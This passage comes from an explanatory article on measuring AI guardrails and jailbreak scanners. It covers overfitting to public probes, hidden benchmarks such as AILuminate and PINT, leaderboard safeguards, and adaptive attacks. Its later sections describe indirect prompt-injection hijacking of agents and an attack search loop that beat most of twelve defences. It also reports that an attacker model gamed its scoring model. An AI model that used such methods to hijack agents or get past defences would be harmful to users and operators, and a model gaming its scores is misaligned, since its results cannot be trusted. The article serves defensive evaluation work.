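| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
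| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop barely shrinks. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap nearly disappears, because this guardrail caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. It had scored better on the public set mainly because it allows most prompts, and a larger share of that set was harmless.

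The table also shows why a small gap is a poor reason to choose a guardrail, since one that guessed at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of judging it. Version 3.3 has a published gap of 38 points, yet it caught almost as many of the new harmful prompts and got only 12% of the harmless ones wrong.

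### What else could explain the drop

The share of harmless prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, but the two sets also differ in their harmful prompts. Most of the public ones are jailbreaks. The new ones include one in which a customer whose grandmother has died pleads for a late refund, and one that asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young counted a guardrail as wrong if it allowed these. One of his examples is a short version of the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, so it isn't new.

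Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists what Qwen3Guard should flag, such as violence, illegal acts and attempts to override a system prompt. The refund plea doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so allowing it may have been correct under that policy. Qwen3Guard can also give a third verdict, "controversial", which users may treat as safe or unsafe. Young doesn't explain how he counted it. If he counted it as safe, some of the misses on borderline prompts may have been "controversial" verdicts.

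A guardrail's score can depend heavily on the kind of attack. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that a version of LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. If someone tested it on known plain requests and then on new jailbreaks, its score would fall by nearly 70 points, even if it had memorised nothing. Testing in the opposite order would raise the score by the same amount.

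This kind of mismatch probably also explains why the filter in *GuardNet* went from a perfect score to zero. It is a prompt-injection detector, and the first test, which had only 50 items, included some prompt injections. The second test came from JailbreakBench, whose harmful prompts are plain requests. Fomin tested what appears to be the same filter on plain harmful requests from other sources, and it caught none of those either.

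### Matched rewrites

A better test uses new prompts that resemble the old ones in everything except their wording. The best-known precedent involves GSM8k, a public set of school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021 and many developers used to show how well their models reasoned. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private at first so that developers couldn't train on them.

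People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write new ones requiring a given number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the answers differed. The team also discarded some problems so that the answers in the two sets were about equally large, since models struggle with big numbers.

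Zhang and colleagues then checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 for the old set and 4.36 for the new one, so the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier.
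- They ran two older models whose training data predated GSM8k. Both did about equally well on the two sets.

With these checks, a drop is much better evidence of overfitting. Some models lost up to 8 points, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing. Even the overfitted models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

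The third check was weaker than it looks, because old models solve few such problems and their scores therefore can't differ much. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) faced the same difficulty in *Benchmark Inflation* when they rewrote part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so they gave the old models extra help, such as worked examples and several guesses. The old models' scores on the two versions differed by 1 to 3 points, but the margin of error for two of the three models was 7 or 8 points. Among 20 newer models, scores on the public version were up to 16 points too high. GPT-4's score was 11 points too high, which is more than a slight mismatch in difficulty would explain.

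Haimes and colleagues had to leave out part of TruthfulQA. Its creators had kept many questions because a particular version of GPT-3 got them wrong, and that version is no longer available to filter new ones. Similarly, many jailbreaks are on a scanner's probe list because they once worked on some model, but a tester's new ones haven't been selected that way. The new prompts may therefore be weaker attacks, which would make an overfitted system look better than it is.

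Testers could try to correct for this by keeping only new prompts that succeed as often as the old ones against some reference model. But this introduces another error, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in the new ImageNet test (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Recht and colleagues had matched old and new pictures by the share of people who agreed with each picture's label, but they asked only about ten people per picture. Most of the candidate pictures were less clear than ImageNet's, so many of those that reached the required share did so partly by luck.

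Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. Those coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half of their next flips will land tails. When the team asked 40 people about each picture, agreement averaged 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias shrank the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, so most of what could have passed for a decade of overfitting was an accidental result of how the pictures were matched.

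For a scanner, a matched rewrite would keep each old probe's goal, attack family, language and approximate length, and the same detector would score the replies. The new set should have the same proportion of harmless requests as the old one, or the tester should report the harmless requests separately. A tester who selects prompts by their results against a reference model should discard those results and measure the selected prompts again.

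Having a language model rewrite the test is cheaper but less reliable. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tried 20 ways of altering benchmarks on models that had passed contamination checks and on copies deliberately trained on the test. A good rewrite should leave the clean model's results unchanged and remove the contaminated copy's advantage, but none of the 20 methods did both well. Light rewording may leave memorised answers useful, and heavy rewording may change what the test measures. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that attacks succeeded far more often after it removed alarming words from two public sets of harmful requests, but its rewrites also serve as jailbreaks, so they aren't matched to the originals in difficulty.

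### The excess gap

Even a careful rewrite may be a little harder than the original. Testers can estimate by how much if they also run both sets on models that nobody has tuned on the old prompts. Suppose a tuned model withstands 98% of the old probes and 70% of the new ones, while untuned models average 90% and 80%. The untuned models can't have overfitted to the old probes, so their 10-point drop presumably reflects harder prompts. The *excess gap* is what remains of the tuned model's drop:

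(98 − 70) − (90 − 80) = 18 points.

If the tuned model had instead scored 98% and 88%, the excess gap would be zero. The tuned model would also have beaten the untuned models by 8 points on both sets, as one would expect after a real fix. In the original example, it scores 10 points lower than the untuned models on new attacks. The tuning may have harmed it, or it may have been weaker to begin with. The best untuned model for comparison is therefore the same system before the repairs, if the developer kept a copy.

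The subtraction assumes that harder prompts raise every model's failure rate by the same number of points. The untuned models' rate doubled, from 10% to 20%, so the increase may instead be proportional. If so, the tuned model's rate should have risen from 2% to 4%, and the excess gap is 26 points instead of 18. On the new image tests, the stronger classifiers tended to lose fewer points, which favours the proportional assumption.

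With enough untuned models, testers can estimate overfitting separately from the difference in difficulty between two tests. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) runs a set of reference models on both tests and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one. The excess is the model's actual score on the old test minus the predicted score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test and 72% on the old one, a gap of 12 points. Because the old test is harder, the curve predicts a score of only 37% on it, so the excess is 35 points.

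Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on models they had contaminated on purpose. It identified 98% of those whose gains didn't carry over to new questions, compared with 71% for the best method that looks for traces of the test in the model. The reference models needn't be perfectly clean, because if some have overfitted too, the predictions for the old test come out too high and the method understates the problem rather than raising false alarms.

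An excess gap combines four scores, so it also combines their random errors. If each score in the worked example came from 200 independent probes, the excess gap's margin of error would be about 10 points either way. With 50 new probes, the margin would be about 17 points, and an excess of 18 points would barely exceed it.

Young's guardrails allow a rough comparison of this kind. On harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard's score drops about 14 points more than WildGuard's, a difference just outside the margin of error. Most of Qwen3Guard's drop therefore also appears in WildGuard, which had a similar score on the public prompts. Both may have overfitted to those prompts, or the new ones may be hard for any guardrail. Young's figures can't distinguish these explanations without a guardrail that is known to be untuned.

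Developers can make their own untuned version by retraining the system without the probes in question. Fomin did this with simple classifiers that detect attacks from a language model's internal activity. He used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving each one out of training in turn and testing on it. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from the same source, and 69.1% when it didn't. On another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples, but the source is the same, so a harder test is unlikely to explain the 25-point difference on the first dataset.

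The classifiers had probably learned to recognise the datasets as well as the attacks. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Since many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, recognising the source was often enough to classify the prompt correctly. The same could happen to a guardrail trained on a scanner's hit log, if all the attacks share the scanner's formatting and the harmless examples don't.

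Retraining takes minutes for classifiers this simple, but it would be expensive for a large model.

### Checks for contamination

An excess gap doesn't show how the score became inflated. Developers who suspect contamination can search their training data for the probes. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a language model for security work, describes a two-stage search. The first stage finds exact copies and shared runs of eight words or word fragments. The second can catch paraphrases by converting the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finding the training examples closest to each test question.

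Such searches can fail for mundane reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model, reports that the first version of a program to remove test questions from training data missed one well-known benchmark because of an error in preparing the text. For a scanner, the search should also cover encoded and translated copies of each probe, since buffs can produce both.

Outsiders usually can't search a guardrail's training data. *TRACE* (2026) lists what the makers of common guardrails have disclosed about theirs. WildGuard's training set is a named collection of 86,759 examples, so anyone with access to it could search it for Young's public prompts. Qwen3Guard, which had the largest drop, was trained on 1.19 million in-house examples that only Alibaba can search.

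Another approach is to measure the probability a model assigns to the exact text of a test question, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8k. Models that assigned its questions higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, such methods work less well when the training data contained a paraphrase, and a report of "no contamination detected" applies only to the tester's method and access. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, adds that later training by reinforcement learning can erase the signal.

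Finding a probe in the training data also doesn't prove that the score is inflated. The Llemma team found a few GSM8k problems in the training data for its mathematics models, yet those models did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k. Math-Shepherd was one of the most overfitted models in the study, although it assigned the GSM8k text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it picked up information about the correct solutions from the model that graded its answers during training. They also point out that developers can overfit by using benchmark scores to choose among versions of a model, which none of these checks would detect.

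## Hidden and regularly replaced probes

Developers can't fit a system to probes they have never seen, so an evaluator can keep the probes secret or replace them before developers adapt to them. Secrecy makes the test harder for outsiders to check and gives developers less help with repairs, and scores are harder to compare from year to year when the probes change.

### AILuminate

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, tests whether general-purpose chatbots give harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. MLCommons bought new prompts from three main suppliers and randomly drew two sets of 12,000 from the pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Developers can use the practice set to find and fix problems. The official set is secret, and companies may publish only grades from that set. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it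 can rotate into the official set. If a system does much worse on the reserve prompts than on the official ones, the official ones may have leaked.

The judge, a group of language models that classifies each reply as harmful or harmless, is secret too. A developer who had a copy could use it as a guardrail and block every reply it would flag. The chatbot would then get a perfect score while still giving some harmful replies that the judge misses.

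MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists four versions of the test:

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Secret | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | Secret | Yes |

The page describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test, which would mean a tenth of the secret prompts are public. This is probably a mistake, since Ghosh and colleagues and MLCommons' launch announcement both describe the demo prompts as a sample of the practice set.

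MLCommons also has rules against tuning systems to its benchmark. Developers may not train a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, and the product they advertise must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. But MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to enforce these rules, and a narrow repair can be hard to tell from a real one.

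The main benchmark barely tests how models respond to determined attackers. Its most sophisticated prompts use simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, and Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert attacker to get far more harmful replies. MLCommons is building a separate jailbreak benchmark and keeps the attack texts secret. It planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5, a draft. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models tested did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test.

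### PINT

The security company Lakera built the Prompt Injection Test (PINT) for guardrails that detect prompt injections and jailbreaks. Its 3,007 English inputs include attacks, ordinary chats, public documents and harmless messages that look like attacks, so the test also penalises over-blocking (Lakera, 2024). Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* cites Goodhart's law and argues that vendors have overfitted to every public prompt-injection benchmark, making the scores uninformative. Lakera therefore doesn't publish the PINT data, though researchers and other vendors can ask for access.

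Some of PINT's attacks come from public datasets, however. Lakera keeps secret which ones it chose, but a vendor that has trained on all the popular public datasets has probably trained on part of PINT.

Lakera also sells one of the products that PINT ranks. In the results up to February 2025, its Lakera Guard came first with 98.1%, ahead of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails with 92.8%. Lakera promises never to train Guard directly on PINT's inputs. But another part of PINT comes from Lakera's private database of attacks, including some from Gandalf, its online prompt-injection game. According to API Evangelist, a site that profiles software interfaces, Lakera also uses data from Gandalf to train its detectors. Guard may therefore have learned from other attacks by the same players, which could give it a large advantage even if Lakera keeps its promise. Fomin's experiments showed that training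 on other prompts from the same source can greatly raise a score.

The security company Check Point bought Lakera in 2025, and Lakera was still advertising Guard's PINT score in May 2026. The advertised score was 97.7%, slightly below the earlier figure. The advertisement gives no test date or dataset version, so a buyer can't tell whether the product or the test changed.

### How a hidden set leaks

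To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the prompts to the company that runs it. That company could record the whole test in one run. Even if nobody there looks for the prompts, they may end up in a later training set along with other users' messages. The company's records wouldn't contain the judge's verdicts, but developers rarely need those to see which requests a model should refuse.

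Ghosh and colleagues include this risk in an appendix on ways AILuminate could fail. One remedy they list is to have the company's engineers confirm that they won't record the prompts. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running open models on their own computers.

Repeated submissions leak information more slowly, through the scores. The appendix also lists a strict limit on the number of evaluations, but MLCommons did not adopt it and encourages developers to keep running practice tests until their model is ready. The online practice test uses the secret judge, so a developer can gradually learn what the judge flags without seeing any official prompts.

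Another weakness of a random split is that it can put prompts from the same template in both halves. If a supplier wrote ten prompts from one template, the chance that all ten land in the official half is about one in a thousand, so a developer who studies the practice half will almost certainly see the template. A filter for that template will then work on the official prompts too. Similar scores on the two halves therefore show that the developer hasn't just memorised individual prompts, but the system may still fail against attacks written by somebody else.

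Secret tests make it harder to check whether the evaluator's interests affected the scores. Lakera ranks its own product, and companies that sponsored AILuminate could have their systems included in the first results. Neither fact shows that the scores are wrong, but outsiders can't look for mislabelled prompts as they could in the examples Young published. HiddenLayer, which develops a competing detector, argues in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* that public benchmarks remain essential for transparency. An independent auditor with access to the secret prompts could partly address this objection.

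### Limiting feedback with the Ladder

Even a well-kept secret wears out if the evaluator answers too many questions about it. Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm called the Ladder to slow this down in machine-learning competitions. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as 2 percentage points, and publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. For a scanner with sealed probes, meaning probes that developers never see, it would work as follows:

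1. The developer submits a version, and the evaluator measures its pass rate on the sealed probes.
2. If this is the first version, or if it beats the last published score by more than the step size, the evaluator rounds the pass rate to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it.
3. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the last published score.

Here is a short run with a step of 2 points:

| Version | Measured pass rate (secret) | Published score |
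|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 82% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 82% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 82% |
| 4 | 84.6% | 84% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 84% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 88% |

Versions 2 and 3 may have scored slightly higher by luck, and the developer learns only that neither was much better than version 1. A team that tries 50 small edits can no longer pick out the edits that happened to raise the score by half a point and combine them. The published score can rise at most 50 times, however many versions the team submits.

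For k adaptive submissions and n test items, the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly as

(log k / n)^(1/3).

Going from 50 submissions to 5,000 multiplies the Ladder's error bound by only about 1.3, whereas the error with exact scores grows tenfold. But halving the bound takes eight times as many probes with the Ladder, compared with four times with exact scores.

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder against their random-guessing attack, using a test with 4,000 hidden answers. An ordinary leaderboard soon gave scores that were far too good, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce. They then used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The rankings barely changed, with a few entries in the top ten moving by one or two places, so honest contestants would have lost very little.

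These experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It compares each new submission with the previous best on every item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. If two versions of a chatbot got different results on 4% of the probes, the step would be about 1.4 percentage points with 200 probes and 0.2 with 10,000.

The guarantee assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company with ten product teams that compare their results would therefore need about ten times as many sealed probes for the same guarantee.

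The Ladder's published score also never falls, a flaw that matters much more for security than for competitions. In the example, version 5 was worse than every earlier version, but the published score stayed at 84%. In a contest, only a team's best entry counts, but a company that released version 5 would be advertising version 4's score. A scanner that uses the Ladder should therefore attach each score to the version that earned it, and should probably warn the developer about large drops, even though every warning gives away a little information.

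### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose another method, Thresholdout, which compares the score on data the developer can see with the score on sealed data. If the two are close, it returns the visible score, so the developer learns only that the sealed score is similar. If they are far apart, it returns the sealed score with a small random error added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. The cut-off between "close" and "far apart" also varies randomly, which makes it harder to work out the sealed score by testing borderline cases.

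Suppose the cut-off is about 4 points and a chatbot withstands 96% of the visible probes. If it withstands 94% of the sealed ones, Thresholdout reports 96%. If it withstands only 81%, Thresholdout might report 81.4%, and the developer has one fewer warning left. The method can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, so a team that makes real fixes would use very few warnings. A team that keeps memorising visible probes would soon run out of them.

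Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on their artificial coin-flip data, for which accuracy measured on an ordinary test set had been over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true value. When they made 20 of the 10,000 attributes slightly informative, the simulated analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection didn't prevent real discoveries. The experiment supports the method, but the proof's full guarantee doesn't apply to it because they used less randomness than the proof requires.

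The hard part for a scanner is making the two sets of probes comparable. If the sealed probes are harder, Thresholdout will flag every scan as overfitting, and honest developers will use up their allotted answers.

### A repair set and a scoring set

Developers have good reasons to dislike hidden probes, because a sealed scan withholds the hit log they need for repairs. If a sealed scan with 1,000 probes reports a pass rate of 95%, the developer can't tell whether the 50 failures all come from one template or are 50 separate weaknesses. Some may be detector errors, which the developer can't dispute without seeing the replies. There is also an ethical problem if the product is already in use, because an evaluator who keeps a working attack secret leaves users exposed.

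The usual compromise is to have a visible set of probes for repair and a sealed set for scoring. Developers get the full hit log for the repair set and can scan with it as often as they like. They get very little information from the scoring set, and only for versions they seriously intend to release. AILuminate's practice and official tests follow this pattern.

The evaluator should put all prompts built from the same template in the same set. Some attack families should appear only in the scoring set, so that the evaluator can tell whether a repair carries over to new families. Both sets also need harmless requests. The people who tune the system shouldn't run the sealed scan.

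It seems reasonable to publish the total score and tell the developer about an attack family only when its score is very poor. A total score on 1,000 sealed probes takes about 10 bits to record, while separate scores for ten families of 100 probes each take about 67 bits in total. Releasing the family scores therefore reveals more about the probes, which then need replacing sooner. Family scores are also less precise. At a pass rate of 95%, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points for a single family, compared with 1.4 for the total.

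If the sealed scan finds a dangerous failure, the evaluator should hand over the prompt, move every probe from that template to the repair set, and replace those probes with others from a reserve. This uses up some probes but protects users.

Suppose a chatbot scores 99% on the repair set and 84% on the scoring set. If the sets are equally hard, the repairs were too narrow. The developer can respond without seeing the sealed scoring prompts, by training on more varied attacks or choosing a defence that depends less on an attack's wording.

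### Building new probes automatically

A public test can also become less useful as models train on it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores on this popular programming benchmark because they increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen during training. Writing a replacement by hand takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it.

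In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built security tests from existing attack programs. They took 200 harmful goals from the public HarmBench collection and ran four attack programs against four small open models to produce a large pool of jailbreak prompts. They then tried the prompts on all four models and selected 500, mainly by how many of the models each prompt could jailbreak. Every model tested faces the same 500 prompts, which makes the scores easier to compare than if a program had searched for new attacks against each one. Anyone can rerun the process with new attacks, models or goals to get a new test.

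They measured the quality of a test in four ways:

- *Effectiveness* is the average attack success rate across the models under test.
- *Separability* is the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so that the test can tell them apart.
- *Versatility* is the share of harmful goals for which at least one prompt works, averaged across models.
- *Coverage* is the share of the original goals that appear in the test at all.

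The table compares three existing tests with four ways of choosing prompts from the pool. The results are for ten models that were not used to build the tests.

| Test | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 27.4% | 75.6% | 42.1% | 97.5% |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
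| New: random choice | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| New: most successful prompts | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| New: best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| New: best prompt per goal, then most successful | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

Choosing only the most successful prompts gave the most effective test, but it left out more than a fifth of the goals and was the worst at telling models apart. Scores bunch together when nearly every prompt works on nearly every model. The third new test looks better for comparing systems, although it is less effective.

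Zhang and colleagues also ran the most effective set on 13 models from outside the development group, including larger models, newer ones and models specialised for medicine or code. They report that more than 60% of the prompts worked on every one, including OpenAI's o1. On 10 of the 13, the attack success rate was above the average for the development models. This is impressive, because the prompts were chosen for working on the development models and should have been more successful there. The result is partly explained by Llama 2, one of the four development models, which is unusually cautious and lowers their average.

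The prompts worked much less well on at least one defended model, a version of Llama 3 8B called RR that appears to use the Circuit Breaker defence. Their attack success rate against it was only 7%. Attacks designed for that defence have been much more successful, so a low score on a ready-made set of prompts, even a new one, may reflect the limits of the prompts as much as the strength of the model.

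The most useful experiment for anyone who wants to renew a test was to build a second set that shared no prompts with the first. The two sets ranked ten models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.822, which means that about four of the 45 pairs of models changed places. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but it doesn't show that each model's pass rate would stay the same, which a developer following one product over time needs to know.

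Replacing the prompts also protects against only some kinds of overfitting. If the second set uses the same goals and the same four attack programs, a developer who memorised the first set will lose the benefit, but one who trained against those programs will keep it. Adding new attack programs would help, and in the experiments it also made the tests more effective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests contain no harmless requests, so a scanner would have to add its own.

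### garak's falling scores

garak renews its probes through ordinary software updates. Its contributors keep adding probes and making the existing ones more aggressive, so garak tells users to expect the same target's scores to fall gradually.

The policy also applies to garak's overall grade, which runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, garak grades each pairing of probe and detector on its pass rate and on how the result compares with other models' results, and keeps the worse of the two grades. It then averages these grades, giving extra weight to failures and to the most important probes. The page warns that garak scores are intentionally not stable over time and that a newer version will most likely give the same system a worse grade. Users should compare grades only when both the version and the settings match, and garak prints a checksum,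 a short code computed from the run, to help them check this.

New probes are hidden only until their release, but the first scan after an update is much more informative than later ones. A developer can take advantage of this by finishing all repairs with the old version of the scanner, then installing the new one and reporting the first results on the new probes separately. This is close to a sealed test and requires nothing extra. It works only once per release, and it fails if the new probes contain old attacks that were already in the training data.

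Retired scoring probes are still useful because attackers keep using old jailbreaks, and a later update to the model may bring back a weakness that the developer had fixed. They belong in the repair set, where a failure still reveals a weakness, although a pass is now only weak evidence that the model is secure.

### Comparing scores across versions

Suppose a chatbot scored 92% on a scanner last year, and this year's chatbot scores 88% on a newer version. The chatbot may have become weaker, or the test may have become harder. Running last year's chatbot on the new version makes the scores comparable. If it scores 83%, this year's chatbot is 5 points better, and if it scores 90%, this year's is 2 points worse.

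The 9-point drop in the first case, from 92% to 83%, may come partly from overfitting, because the developer had probably tuned last year's chatbot to the old probes. The new probes are therefore not necessarily 9 points harder. The comparison between 83% and 88% is fair whatever caused the drop, provided that neither chatbot has been tuned on the new probes. Running the new model on the old probes is less useful, since the developer has had another year to tune it to them.

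To make this possible, a developer has to keep a working copy of the old system, including its system prompt, guardrails and settings. That is easy with an open model but may be impossible with a commercial one that the provider has withdrawn. An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping several open models as fixed reference points and running them on every version. If only the detectors have changed, nobody needs the old system, because the new detectors can rescore the old replies saved in garak's report file.

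When many systems have taken many tests, statistics can supply some of the missing comparisons. The research group Epoch AI places 264 AI models on one scale by fitting a statistical model to their scores on 59 benchmarks, according to its *Included benchmarks* page. It treats the old and new versions of its FrontierMath test as separate benchmarks and links them through the models that have taken several tests. A single scale would work less well for attacks, because a model can improve against most attack families and hardly at all against one, as Llama did in Paulus and colleagues' training. Linking the test versions separately for each attack family would be safer.

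Every AILuminate grade except the top one, which requires no more than 0.1% harmful replies, depends on how a system compares with a reference based on the two best small open models. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 1.8% of the prompts. If the reference's rate is 2%, the chatbot's grade is "Good". If better open models later bring the reference down to 0.5%, the same chatbot gets a "Poor" on the same prompts. A relative grade suits a buyer who is choosing among current products, but the percentage is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a product has improved. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between official results from the same version and language, and companies that cite an outdated version must label the result obsolete.

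## Attacks designed for the system under test

Sealed or newly written probes stop developers from fitting a system to the test, but they are usually written without that system in mind. Real attackers can study their target, try an attack and change it when it fails. An *adaptive attack* is one designed, or found by searching, to beat the particular defence under test. Such attacks often beat systems that withstand almost everything on a fixed list.

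### The average attack and the best attack

Suppose a scanner tries 100 attack methods on a chatbot, which always withstands 99 of them and always fails against the other one. The chatbot's pass rate is 99%, but anyone who finds the method that works succeeds every time. If the scanner's maintainers add 100 more old methods that the chatbot withstands, the pass rate rises to 99.5%, but the attacker still succeeds every time.

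If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, a scan with n attacks measures the average

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n.

The security of the system depends on the largest s(a) among all the attacks an attacker could find with the time and money available. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that cryptographers have long judged their work this way, assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power.

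Nobody can calculate the worst behaviour a language model is capable of across all possible inputs. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find therefore shows only that the model can be at least that bad.

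### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. *Propose.* The attacker writes some candidate attacks.
2. *Score.* The attacker tries them on the defended system and rates how close each one came to the goal.
3. *Select.* The attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. *Update.* The attacker uses the results to decide what to try next, and the loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

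They used four kinds of attacker. The first was a program that used the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The second was a language model that learned to write attacks by trial and error. The third was a program that had a language model revise earlier attempts. The fourth kind was human.

The score usually has to be finer than pass or fail, because when every early attempt fails, a yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish the attempts that came closer. The search program therefore had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. But such a rating is a proxy, and the attacker can game it. In one experiment, the trained attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

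### CAISI's agent-hijacking tests

Most research on adaptive attacks now concerns *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich, simulates this. While working on a user's task, the agent comes across instructions to do something else, such as forward private files.

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described AgentDojo tests of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model Anthropic had released the previous October. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it, using a random subset of the user tasks in a simulated workplace, and tried them on the other tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest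 known attack.

The testers held some tasks back, so the result can't be due to an attack that worked only on the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and team-chat environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's environment.

CAISI also repeated its attacks for five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% within 25. Even if each attempt had only an independent 10% chance of success, about 93% of cases would have succeeded within 25 attempts. About a fifth of the cases therefore seem to have resisted the attack almost completely, and an attacker would have needed a different attack for them, not more attempts.

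The average also combines very different harms. One of the five tasks sent a harmless email to a stranger. Another downloaded and ran a malicious program, and often succeeded. Stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom succeeded less often but would do much more damage.

### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

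Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search program raised this to 96%. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four guardrails, but the search succeeded against it 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On one model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how it works, and 95% of the time with full information.

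The table shows results for two models on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack uses one well-known template, and the search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. The "tasks completed" column shows how often the agent did its ordinary work.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
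|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
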